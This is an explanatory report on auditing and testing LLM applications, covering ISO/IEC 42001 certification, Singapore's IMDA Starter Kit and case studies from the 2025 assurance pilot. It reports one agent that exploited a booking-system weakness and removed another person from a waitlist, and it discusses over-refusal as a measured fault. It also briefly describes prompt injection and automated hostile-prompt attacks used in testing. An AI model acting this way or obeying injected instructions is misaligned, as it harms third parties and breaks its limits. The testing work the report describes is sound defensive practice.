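Large companies have also had trouble measuring outcomes. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent 12 months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI against ethical principles. Earlier research had focused on evaluation metrics and how to present them, but AstraZeneca's main difficulties were those of running any large organisation: applying the same standards across units that made their own decisions, settling what the audit should cover, getting staff to change how they worked, and measuring outcomes. TVS avoided many of these difficulties by starting with one assistant and one AI team. It still had trouble measuring outcomes, which suggests that working on a small scale does not solve that problem by itself.

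Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed staff at technology companies whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that company policies, daily practice and results were only loosely connected. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns. Managers rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships these staff relied on. As a result, employees who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

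Both studies describe conditions before most companies used language models, and the position of such staff may have changed since. The point about numbers still fits TVS fairly well. The software records usage automatically, but someone has to take the time, and possibly lose some goodwill, to find out how often an assistant is wrong. When a company rewards what it can count, a team that can show rising usage has an advantage over a colleague who raises a concern.

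ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses the personal risk. One of its reference controls is a process for reporting concerns about an AI system, and the accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified people with the power to investigate, and protection from reprisals. A company must justify omitting the control, but not ignoring the guidance. Top management must also make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and someone responsible for reporting on the management system's performance. The company decides whether either person can hold back a release. Reyero Lobo and colleagues do not say who at TVS could withdraw Sidekick.

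### What a certificate attests

A company can follow ISO/IEC 42001 on its own or pay an outside body to audit and certify it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that TVS adopted the standard but do not mention a certificate. A certificate would confirm that TVS had an AI management system that met the requirements and that it followed its own procedures, but not that Sidekick was accurate, secure or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI in physical systems such as vehicles, also notes that an auditor who checks conformity with the standard is not evaluating the AI system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act.

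An auditor might confirm that TVS had chosen its indicators, collected the data and discussed the results at the proper meetings, and recommend a certificate even if one in ten of the assistant's answers was wrong. A more thorough auditor would ask why the risk assessment did not mention wrong answers. The value of a certificate therefore depends a good deal on the auditor.

This was the worry behind ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that ISO (2025) published in July 2025. BSI (2025), the British standards body, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and a shortage of qualified auditors. Hundreds of British firms were selling AI assurance, and AI developers provided many of the services. BSI sells certification, so it stands to gain from rules that keep out less careful rivals, but the concern about independence is sensible.

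India's accreditation board for certifiers sets out the rules clause by clause in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that combines ISO/IEC 42006 with the older general standard for certifiers. The main ones are these:

- **Independence.** A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name.
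- **Experience.** Each auditor needs at least four years' practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing.
- **Tracing harm.** The audit team must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affected people back to the responsible part of the management system.
- **Two stages.** Auditors first examine the design of the system and its documents. They then check whether the company has put it into effect and follows its own policies.
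- **Repeat visits.** The certifier audits the company again in each of the next two years, and renewal requires a full audit in the third.

The requirement about tracing harm is the most relevant to ethical risk, because it gives auditors a reason to start from an incident and work backwards rather than start from the paperwork. They can do this only if the company records its incidents, which a firm that counts only prompts and users would not do. The experience requirement is temporarily relaxed. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, an audit team leader may substitute three information-security audits for the three AI management audits that the standard otherwise requires.

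A company may tell the certifier that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. The certifier must then judge whether it can audit the system adequately without that material, and must not proceed if it cannot. Even with full access, auditors examine only samples, and they must say so in their report.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The statement is needed because a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 validates the organisation, and a hurried buyer may well take it as validation of the tool. In BSI's survey of 8,911 working people in eight countries, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. A supplier that wants a mark of conformity on the product needs a separate product-certification scheme. ISO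 explains that such a scheme can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating tests.

There is little evidence yet on how widely companies have adopted the standard, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications. A buyer can learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, because the statement shows which of the 38 controls the company left out and why. The certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on. The buyer may have to persuade the company to share the statement, since the company need only make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

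## Singapore's Starter Kit: turning risks into tests and pass marks

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its AI risks but lets it decide what to test and which results are good enough. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives advice on both in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a voluntary guide for organisations about to release an application. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, draws on comments from more than 60 companies and on a 2025 pilot in which outside firms tested 17 applications.

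Testing has three steps: choosing the risks and setting a pass mark for each, running the tests, and analysing the results. The tests apply to the whole application, because a company can make a good model worse by building on it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and the University of California, Berkeley, cites experiments in which a model became less safe after developers trained it further on harmless data, connected it to a store of documents, or slightly changed its instructions. A shop that turns a model into a chatbot makes at least one of these changes.

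### Five risks and two ways to choose among them

IMDA concentrates on the five risks it considers most common for companies. The middle column below applies them to the shop's chatbot.

| Risk | What might happen at the shop | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot invents a refund deadline | Compare answers with correct ones or with company documents; ask questions outside its subject |
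| Bias in decision making | It recommends goodwill refunds more readily for some groups | Compare errors between groups; change one attribute |
| Undesirable content | It encourages a customer who mentions self-harm | Send requests ranging from innocent to malicious |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's address | Ask for restricted data, openly and by trickery |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A customer tells it to ignore its instructions, and it does | Type in known attacks; hide others in documents it reads |

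FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*, which presumably describes the earlier draft, lists only four risks and omits bias. Overreliance, which is on NIST's list, is still missing from the Starter Kit. It can develop over weeks of conversation in which each answer looks acceptable, so none of the five sets of tests is likely to find it.

In most of the tests, testers put questions to the application and judge only its output. If the results are poor, developers test the parts separately. For an assistant that looks up documents, as Sidekick does, IMDA compares this to marking an open-book exam. A student who gets the answer wrong may have found the wrong chapter or misread the right one, and each mistake needs a different fix. Testing the parts can also expose a fault behind a correct answer, for instance if the software retrieved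 irrelevant documents but the model answered correctly without them.

An application can also score well on safety by refusing nearly everything, so IMDA wants testers to count refusals of reasonable requests too.

Few companies can test thoroughly for every risk, but they can shorten the list in two ways. In "structured down-selection", a team starts from a comprehensive list, often one linked to regulations, and rates how much each risk matters for its application. In the "bottom-up approach", the team starts from what matters to the company and the people affected, without consulting a list at first. IMDA considers the second method faster but warns that the team may have to justify its choices later. The first gives more assurance when the stakes are high. The shop would do well to use both, since a team that thinks only about refunds might overlook the crisis chats unless it also checks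 a list that includes self-harm.

Teams that want to grade risks more finely can judge severity and likelihood separately. Severity depends on whether the application is used in a high-stakes field such as health, whether the public uses it, whether it is connected to other systems, and whom it affects. Those affected may include people who never use it, and the harm is usually greater if they are children or otherwise vulnerable. Harm is more likely if the task is complex, if users can type whatever they like, if the company has trained the model further, or if nobody checks the output or there is too much to check carefully. Teams can also use the supplier's test results to estimate likelihood.

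IMDA says organisations generally treat a risk as material if a bad answer could damage their reputation or cause them legal trouble. It lists effects on people's safety and life opportunities afterwards, among "other common considerations". That order probably reflects corporate practice, but a team assessing ethical risk should put the effects on people first.

### The medical chatbot

IMDA gives the example of a chatbot for medical staff to show how a team selects risks. The team first lists the chatbot's common uses, which are summarising patients' histories and advising on triage (how urgently a patient needs care, and what kind). It then checks each use against the five risks. A summary might omit something important or include a condition the patient never had. When advising on triage, the chatbot might misinterpret symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment, or systematically recommend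 a lower level of care for some groups. Finally, the team decides which of these risks are material.

IMDA considers data leakage and adversarial prompts lesser concerns because only staff use the chatbot, though it still recommends a few simple tests for risks that a team has ranked low. This seems a little relaxed, since an employee might use the chatbot to read a neighbour's records. An outsider might not need a login to attack the chatbot, because anyone who can send the hospital a letter can hide instructions in it for the chatbot to read. IMDA covers such attacks, which it calls "indirect prompt injection", elsewhere in the kit.

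The hospital could test the summaries with IMDA's method for long answers. Testers split each summary into separate claims and compare them with an expert's list of claims. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are accurate, and completeness is the share of the expert's claims that the summary includes. Suppose the expert lists ten claims about a patient, and the summary includes nine of them and nothing false. It would score 100% for precision and 90% for completeness, but it would still be dangerous if the missing claim was that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

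The AI Verify Foundation, IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, gives a similar example in its report on the 2025 pilot. A wrong polyp count might invalidate an entire colonoscopy summary, but a standard measure may give the count no more weight than any other detail. The hospital therefore needs a separate pass mark for the most important facts.

### Setting the pass mark

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because made-up details may be acceptable in a poetry application but not in a medical one. Each company chooses its own mark, and should do so before testing so that it can't fit the mark to the results. It may tighten or relax the mark afterwards if it has evidence and documents the reason. For example, it might accept more errors in an application's drafts after assigning a person to review them. This is sensible, but the same company sets the mark and decides whether a change is justified,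 so outsiders can check that it acted in good faith only if it discloses the original mark.

An application must pass every test for grave or illegal outputs, such as help with terrorism or encouragement of self-harm. IMDA calls this requirement a "hard gate". A regulation may also impose a fixed standard. In all other cases, IMDA suggests setting the pass mark by comparison, though each comparison it suggests has a weakness.

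| Compare the application with | Usual pass mark | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People who did the task before | At least as good | The company may not know how often its staff were wrong |
| Similar applications | At least average | The average may be poor, and most public rankings cover models instead |
| The underlying model | At least as safe | The model may not be safe enough for this use |
| The previous version | At least as safe | Declines too small to detect can add up over many versions |
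| Its own results in a quick trial | Whatever seems realistic | The mark may only reflect what the application already achieves |

GovTech's *Litmus* is a testing service for Singapore government applications, which the agency labelled a proof of concept in 2025. Developers can set it to run automatically when they change an application's code. According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts in categories that include security, specialised advice, undesirable content and political content. The default pass mark is 95% safe answers, which users can adjust, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. IMDA accepts some failures because it expects that most users will not try sophisticated attacks and that no application may be able to withstand all of them. But if any failure involves a grave harm, such as dangerous specialised advice, developers must investigate and correct it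 regardless of the score.

Whether the other failures are tolerable depends partly on which categories they fall into. If 400 of the prompts were about politics and all 80 failures were among them, one in five political answers would be unsafe, but the application would still reach 95% overall. IMDA recommends breaking down the results by category, which would reveal the problem. A separate pass mark for each category would stop the release.

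The 95% standard is fairly demanding for a model on its own. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* scores models on how often they refuse or safely redirect hostile prompts written for Singapore, some in the local variety of English. The best third score at least 88%, and the worst third 84% or less. The two services use different prompts, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a developer who wants 95% will probably need filters or better instructions as well as a good model.

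### How much a clean test can prove

A pass mark means little without the number of tests behind it. Suppose an application fails on a proportion *p* of questions of some kind, and testers ask it *n* such questions independently. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for small *p* is

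*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one.

| Prompts, with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A tester needs 59 safe answers out of 59 to show, with this confidence, that an application would give safe answers at least 95% of the time, so 50 out of 50 is not quite enough.

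A company can make even the strictest absolute pass mark, zero failures, easy to reach by using fewer prompts. By the same arithmetic, an application that mishandles 1% of crisis chats has an 82% chance of passing a zero-failure test with 20 prompts, but only a 5% chance with 300. A zero-failure rule therefore needs a minimum number of prompts. IMDA acknowledges that a pass shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the test.

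If one in 1,000 of the shop's 200,000 monthly chats involves a crisis, 300 tests without a failure would still be consistent with mishandling up to about two of those 200 crisis chats each month. Lowering that limit to one a year would require roughly 7,200 tests without a failure.

Larger samples also help when the pass mark allows some failures. An application that gives unsafe answers to 8% of prompts would pass a test that requires 95% of answers to be safe about 18% of the time if testers used 100 prompts, and almost never if they used 1,600.

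The report on the 2025 pilot contains a mistake about rare failures. In a guest article there, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence at approximately 10,000 for each category of risk. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit. In fact, 10,000 prompts would produce one such failure on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is only

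1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

For a 99.99% chance of catching the failure, *n* must satisfy (1 − 0.0001)^*n* = 0.0001, which gives about 92,000. The correction strengthens Mohiuddin's main point, that testers cannot realistically find very rare failures by brute force. But a company that relied on the smaller number would have more than a one in three chance of missing such a failure, while believing the chance was one in 10,000.

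These formulas assume that the prompts are independent and typical of the situations the company cares about, and usually they are neither. If a tester writes ten questions and has software reword each of them 30 times, the 300 prompts may provide little more information than the original ten. Repeating a question is useful for measuring how much the model's answers to it vary, but provides little information about other questions. A model judge that overlooks some unsafe answers will also make the results look too good, which is one reason IMDA wants people to check a sample of the judge's grades.

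Test prompts are also not a random sample of real use. GovTech wrote Litmus's prompts to provoke bad answers, so a 5% failure rate on them does not mean that 5% of citizens will get a bad answer. The true rate could be much lower, or it could be higher among people whose situation the prompts don't cover. To measure the rate in ordinary use, a company needs a random sample of real conversations, which it can get only from a trial with users or after release.

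### Changing one attribute to test for bias

IMDA describes two methods for testing bias in decisions but recommends no public set of test questions, because what counts as fair depends on the use. One method, parity testing, compares results between groups, for example by checking whether a hiring tool overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. Testers need to know which applicants were qualified, and past judgements about that may themselves be unfair.

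Perturbation testing avoids this difficulty. Testers change one attribute that should make no difference, such as the name or gender on a CV, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. They don't need to know whether the applicant deserves an interview, only that the answer should not depend on the name. The change must be thorough, because other details can reveal the same attribute. IMDA's example is completed National Service, which in Singapore suggests that an applicant is a male citizen. If a tester changed "male" to "female" but left that line in place, the new CV would be unusual and no longer equivalent to the original. Testers should also try combinations, such as gender together with caring responsibilities, and read the tool's explanations. A tool might recommend both versions of an applicant but describe the female version as naturally suited to the job because she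 is a woman.

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that change. Suppose testers submit 200 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and 12 decisions change, nine to the woman's disadvantage and three to the man's. The flip rate is 6%. Some of those changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to an identical CV, so the testers should also submit some CVs twice unchanged. The direction of the changes can also be evidence of bias, but if the name had no effect, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would still occur about 15% of the time. With 400 CVs and a split of 18 to 6, that probability falls to about 2%, so the evidence of bias would be much stronger.

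During the 2025 pilot, the assurance company Asenion used this method to test the Taiwanese firm Mind Interview's tool for scoring job candidates' interview answers. Asenion invented candidates who differed in gender, race or both but gave identical answers. It then applied the American "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate may indicate bias if it is less than 80% of another group's. IMDA published the method but no results.

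The four-fifths rule is too lenient for this kind of test. With real applicants, some tolerance is reasonable because a gap between groups may partly reflect differences in their answers. But Asenion's invented candidates gave the same answers, so only gender or chance could explain a gap between men and women. The tool could have passed 50% of the men and 41% of the women and still satisfied the rule.

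### Finding risks by questionnaire or software

All these tests depend on someone first identifying the right risks. Existing lists cover what can go wrong with language models in general, and existing tests measure how often it does, but neither shows a team which risks apply to its own product. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) set out to fill this gap in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*. They reviewed questionnaires for identifying AI risks and concluded that none produced a list that fully reflected a particular use.

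They set four requirements for a better one. It should cover every part of the system, including the data, the model, the instructions and the circumstances of use. The way the system is used should determine which risks matter. Each question should go to the people who know the relevant part, at the stage when they know it. The questions must also make sense to people who know little about AI risk. The shop, for example, would ask its customer-service manager, rather than an engineer, what distressed customers write.

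Piorkowski and colleagues also expect savings, because a company that has listed a model's risks once can reuse the list for other applications of the model. Reusing the list is reasonable, but the company still has to test each application again, because experiments cited in *Measuring What Matters* suggest that a model's safety can change when a company adds documents or new instructions.

Software can help identify risks. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, also from IBM, that is unrelated to GovTech's service of the same name. A user describes an application, and the tool checks risks from the same list of 24 that Saeri and colleagues used for company reports. For each risk, it forms a claim such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system", splits the claim into smaller ones, and searches the web for evidence. It marks the risk as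 relevant if the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims.

The researchers tested the tool on 320 pairs of an application and a risk. They adapted 200 of these from recorded incidents, so the risk was real, and had ChatGPT write the other 120 as cases where the risk did not apply. They presented every pair twice, once claiming that the risk applied and once claiming that it did not, which amounts to a perturbation test. They also gave the same task to an ordinary language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged risks that were real with the share of real risks that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

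| | Real risks missed (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, "is a risk" | 1 | 32 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary model, "is not a risk" | 0 | 55 | 0.87 |
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |

Changing the wording left LITMUS's F1 score the same but changed its errors a good deal, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to the wording. At least 41 of its 320 verdicts (13%) must have flipped, compared with at least 24 (7.5%) for the ordinary model. LITMUS missed 23 real risks under the second wording, up from four under the first. A missed risk is usually worse than a false alarm, because nobody will test for it. A program that marked every risk as relevant would miss none and have an F1 score of 0.77.

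LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its evidence, because it links to pages it has retrieved. When the researchers checked 75 citations from the ordinary model, fewer than one in five had all the details right. But real sources can still mislead, as they did in a test case from the property company Zillow, which closed its home-buying business after its software predicted prices badly. LITMUS found research on accurate methods of predicting house prices and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk.

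The tool also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to reject a risk, so it will tend to miss dangers that nobody has documented. It does not estimate how likely or serious a harm would be. Tirupathi and colleagues recommend using it alongside experts, which seems right because the tool could remind the shop of known risks while staff who read the chats looked for new ones.

### Adding ethical risks into one score

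Once a team has identified and measured its risks, it may want to combine them into a single number. *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes an Ethical Risk Score for how developers collect and use training data. An auditor answers 23 weighted yes-or-no questions about how the developer obtained the data, transparency, the potential for harm, and the rights of the people the data describes. The score is the sum of these four parts, and a higher score is worse.

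Khan and Prithula apply the score to two invented firms: Alpha, which makes a medical model, and Beta, which makes a model that advises students. They report totals of 1.4 for Alpha and 8.4 for Beta, but their own formulas and answers give a different total for Beta.

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing of data | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Potential for harm | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency | 0.25 | 3 |
| People's rights | 0.9 | 0.9 |
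| Total | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The error in the total is easy to fix, but the zeros for harm are more serious. Both firms answer yes to "Will this data be used to harm the subject?" The formula multiplies harm to people by a number that is zero whenever a firm respects the privacy terms people asked for. Both firms respect those terms, so the harm they intend adds nothing to the score.

Even if the privacy terms were broken, the intention to harm would add only 0.045 to the total, less than a fifth of the 0.25 added for failing to credit the data's owner. Khan and Prithula present the weights as a prototype for experts to revise, and better weights would remove this particular absurdity.

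Whatever weights a company chooses, adding up results lets a good result on one question offset a bad result on another. If the shop added up its results, excellent record-keeping could make up for mishandled crisis chats. IMDA's approach is safer in this respect, because an application that fails a hard gate needs correction however well it does elsewhere. A total might still help a company rank the applications that have passed every absolute mark, provided it also keeps the separate results.

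## Singapore's assurance pilot: outside testers and 17 applications

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the pilot behind the Starter Kit, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in February 2025. Specialist firms tested language-model applications that other organisations had built or deployed. By May the organisers had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Fifteen of the firms did the testing, and the other, Ragas, only gave advice.

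Twelve of the applications were for staff, such as a tool that drafts emails to a bank's wealthier clients, and five were for outside users, such as an airport's chatbot. Nine were in full use, seven were open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve of the 17 had a "human in the loop", meaning that a person was involved between the model's output and its effect.

The testing firm could not be the organisation that had built or deployed the application. It had to test how the whole application behaved, not just the model, whereas auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 check whether a company has followed its procedures.

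### What the deployers chose to test

Each deployer decided which risks mattered most to it and tested some of them during the pilot. AI Verify Foundation charts the choices as follows.

| Risk | Applications tested for it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers | 15 |
| Breach of rules specific to the use | 9 |
| Unsafe content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
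| Weak security | 3 |
| Disclosure of data | 3 |
| Too little openness with users | 1 |

The same chart shows 15 more instances in which a deployer gave a risk high priority but did not test it. Accuracy was likely to rank first, because 15 of the applications summarised text and 13 looked up documents to answer questions.

There is a good case for letting deployers choose which risks to test. Fourtitude, which supplies chatbots to public services and utilities in Malaysia, wanted to know whether they might offend the country's religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. A general test written elsewhere would probably miss that. CheckMate, whose tool tells people whether a message is a scam, worried that attackers could trick it into calling a fraudulent message authentic.

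But deployers may also favour testing for risks to themselves, since as many tested for damage to their reputation as for unfair bias. Eight of the applications classified things or made recommendations, uses in which bias often does the most damage. Only five deployers tested for bias, so at least three of those eight applications went without such a test. That may have been sensible in some cases, because a tool that counts polyps, for example, leaves little room for unfair bias. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to justify each control it leaves out, and a similar rule in the pilot would have made the omissions easier to judge.

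Having only one test of openness with users is less worrying, because anyone can open a chatbot and check whether it discloses that it is software, without hiring a testing firm.

### Changi General Hospital: testing inside the application

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, used a model to summarise reports on colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) and on the tissue doctors removed. Each summary ended with a follow-up recommendation for the patient, which was supposed to comply with guidelines from a group of American medical societies. The hospital wanted to use the tool widely without a person checking every summary, so it needed an automatic test it could trust.

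Testing had begun with an off-the-shelf measure that gave the whole summary one score, which can hide a single disastrous mistake, such as the wrong polyp count. The consulting company SoftServe therefore helped the hospital test the steps separately. The hospital changed its instructions to the model so that the application also listed eight key facts in a fixed format, including the number of polyps and the size of the largest adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. SoftServe then wrote the guideline's decision tree as a program that takes these facts and returns the matching recommendation. AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) lists five tests.

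| Test | What it compares | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A | The application's facts with the experts' facts | The model misread the reports |
| B | The application's recommendation with the experts' | The advice is wrong |
| C | The application's facts with one another | They contradict each other, such as no adenomas but a largest adenoma of 8 mm |
| D | The application's recommendation with the one the program derives from the application's facts | The model misapplied the guideline |
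| E | The experts' answers with one another | The answer key is wrong |

The results are more useful together than separately. If an application passes A but fails D, the model read the reports correctly but misapplied the guideline. The remedy is to improve the instructions about the guideline or let the program make the recommendation. An application that fails A but passes D needs better extraction, because it applied the guideline properly to the wrong facts.

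The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential, but they disclosed that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the fact check had failed. Suppose the guideline called for another colonoscopy in three years if a patient had at least five adenomas or one of at least 10 mm, and otherwise allowed a longer wait. If a patient has six adenomas, the largest 12 mm, and the model misreads 12 as 2, the recommendation is still three years because six adenomas are enough. If the next patient has two adenomas, the larger also 12 mm, the same misreading produces a dangerous delay. A tester who saw only the first patient's recommendation would have no reason to suspect a fault.

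Small error rates also add up. If the model got each fact right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right in only about 85% of cases (0.98^8). The application extracted the facts all at once, but SoftServe found that extracting them one at a time seemed to be significantly more accurate. SoftServe would not have identified that remedy from a single score for the finished summary.

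The method had weaknesses. The program lacked rules for a few unusual cases, so it could mark a correct recommendation as wrong. Nobody ran test E during the pilot, so errors in the answer key could have lowered the application's score or hidden its mistakes. The sample had only about 100 reports, so even a perfect score would have left an error rate of nearly 3% possible. SoftServe suggested that estimating accuracy in real use might take 1,000 reports.

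Intermediate checks matter even more for agents, applications that carry out tasks by operating other software. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026) reports an example that Ng Cher Pong, the chief executive of IMDA, gave in October 2026. An agent booking a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. This could have counted as a success in a test that checked only whether the user got a place.

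### Changi Airport: measuring wrongful refusals

Changi Airport Group's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, transit and shops. It looks up airport information and has one filter for questions and another for replies. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes two firms' tests of the chatbot.

PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot with software that keeps rewriting hostile prompts based on the chatbot's replies. It sent about 27,000 prompts in six areas, including hate and illegal activities. A model judge graded each reply on a scale from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and PRISM Eval counted a grade of 3 or more as a successful attack.

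Guardrails AI instead simulated ordinary and slightly unusual customers, in about 100 conversations per topic. It tested whether the chatbot made up answers, used toxic language or wrongly refused reasonable questions that it had the information to answer.

The last measure guards against a chatbot that looks safe only because it refuses too much. For example, an overly strict filter might mistake a traveller's question about carrying insulin needles on board for one about smuggling weapons.

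The airport measured the share of refused requests that were within AskMax's remit and covered by its information. The share of reasonable requests refused is a better guide to how the chatbot handles them, because the airport's figure also depends on how many offensive requests arrive. Suppose that AskMax receives 940 reasonable requests and 60 offensive ones, and refuses 20 of the reasonable ones and all the offensive ones. A quarter of its refusals are wrong (20 of 80), although it refuses only about 2% of reasonable requests. If it then receives and refuses another 240 offensive requests, the share of wrongful refusals falls to about 6%, even though the same 20 reasonable requests were refused.

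The test for made-up answers also could not detect errors in its reference material. The judge compared each claim with a copy of the airport's own information, so an answer that repeated an out-of-date bus timetable from that copy would pass.

PRISM Eval's results were harder to interpret because there is no accepted standard for how much hostile prompting a public chatbot should withstand. The firm reported the average number of steps it needed to get a bad answer, and the airport had to judge that number against its own expectations. A comparison with models that lacked AskMax's filters and data helped only a little.

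### Model judges

Reading 27,000 replies by hand would take too long, so most of the pilot's testers used a language model to grade at least some of the answers. AI Verify Foundation puts the number of testers who did this at 14 in its text and 13 in its table. Its figures also differ for human reviewers (13 in the text, 14 in the table) and fixed rules (10 in the text, 9 in the table). On either count, testers used model judges and human reviewers about equally often, and many used both.

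A tester instructs a model judge in ordinary language. *Eval-driven development*, a guide by Girme, Miller and colleagues to how Airbnb tests its applications, gives the example of a judge that grades the readability of short descriptions of holiday homes. The prompt tells the judge to give 1 if the text reads cleanly and 0 if it has any fault on a list, such as jargon, a pushy tone or bad grammar. It includes examples with their correct scores, and asks for the reason as well as the score. The guide recommends a separate judge for each quality, and a different model from the one that wrote the answers. A judge for the shop's chatbot might give 0 to any reply that stated a refund condition missing from the shop's written policy.

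Testers then need to check the judge's verdicts against people's. Girme and colleagues recommend that experts label 50 to 100 examples, including bad ones, and that testers revise the judge's instructions until its agreement with the experts reaches the high 80s or 90s per cent. In their fictionalised example, the judge at first agreed with a product manager 78% of the time, because it was marking accurate paraphrases as false. Revising the instructions raised agreement to 88%.

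These percentages are imprecise. With 60 labelled examples, as in the Airbnb story, an observed 88% is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 94%. The observed rate is also likely to be too high if the tester measured it on the same examples that guided the revisions, so it is wise to keep some examples back for a final check. A target of 100% is unrealistic because experts disagree among themselves.

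A poor judge can also have high agreement when bad answers are rare. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 test answers are bad, and the judge's verdicts are as follows.

| | Judge says bad | Judge says good |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad answers | 30 | 20 |
| 950 good answers | 19 | 931 |

The judge's ratings match the experts' on 961 answers, or 96%, which is well within Airbnb's target. But it misses 40% of the bad answers, and a judge that approved everything would still score 95%. The judge flags 49 answers as bad, which is almost exactly the true number because its false alarms offset the faults it missed, so the shop might not notice the problem from the total either.

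Cohen's kappa, which Girme and colleagues suggest as a possible measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and experts gave their verdicts independently, each at its own usual rate. Here *p*ₒ is 0.961 and *p*ₑ about 0.906, so κ is about 0.59. The judge that approves everything gets 0. For a grave harm, though, the most useful figure is simply the share of bad answers that the judge catches, which is 60% in this example.

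*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, warns that a model judge can also give different verdicts on different runs and may have the same biases as the application it grades. If both use the same model, the judge may accept a false claim because it would have made the same one. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC, raises this risk in a guest article in the pilot report but adds that PwC had not observed it in its own assessments. PwC offers model-judge testing to clients, so independent evidence would be useful.

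Guardrails AI revised its three automated judges for AskMax over three or four rounds, and its staff reviewed a sample of the verdicts from every topic. Reviewers have to include answers that the judge passed, because checking only flagged answers would not reveal the bad ones it missed. Testers can avoid some of these problems by using fixed rules wherever the right answer is definite. SoftServe's program always gives the same recommendation for the same eight facts, and anyone who can read the code can see why.

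### Costs and obstacles

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, partly because the pairs spent so much time deciding what to test and how. Many pairs needed 50–100 hours in total, over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours. Charges for using the models seem to have been small. The table shows two examples from the pilot and one from the programme that followed.

| Application | Tester | Reported effort |
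|---|---|---|
| Hospital summaries | SoftServe | About 30 hours for both sides |
| AskMax, hostile prompts only | PRISM Eval | About 50 hours each for the airport and the tester, plus a week's work by the chatbot's developer |
| SAVOS, a hiring tool | Asenion | About 100 hours for the company and 120 for the tester |

These figures exclude any fee for the tester, and some testers may have worked for free to gain experience or customers. Even so, 50–100 hours is one to three weeks' work for one person, which is modest for an application that thousands of people will use, though it may be too much for a small business. Specialists' time was harder to find than money for computing, because labelling the hospital's reports required someone with medical knowledge, who was also needed elsewhere.

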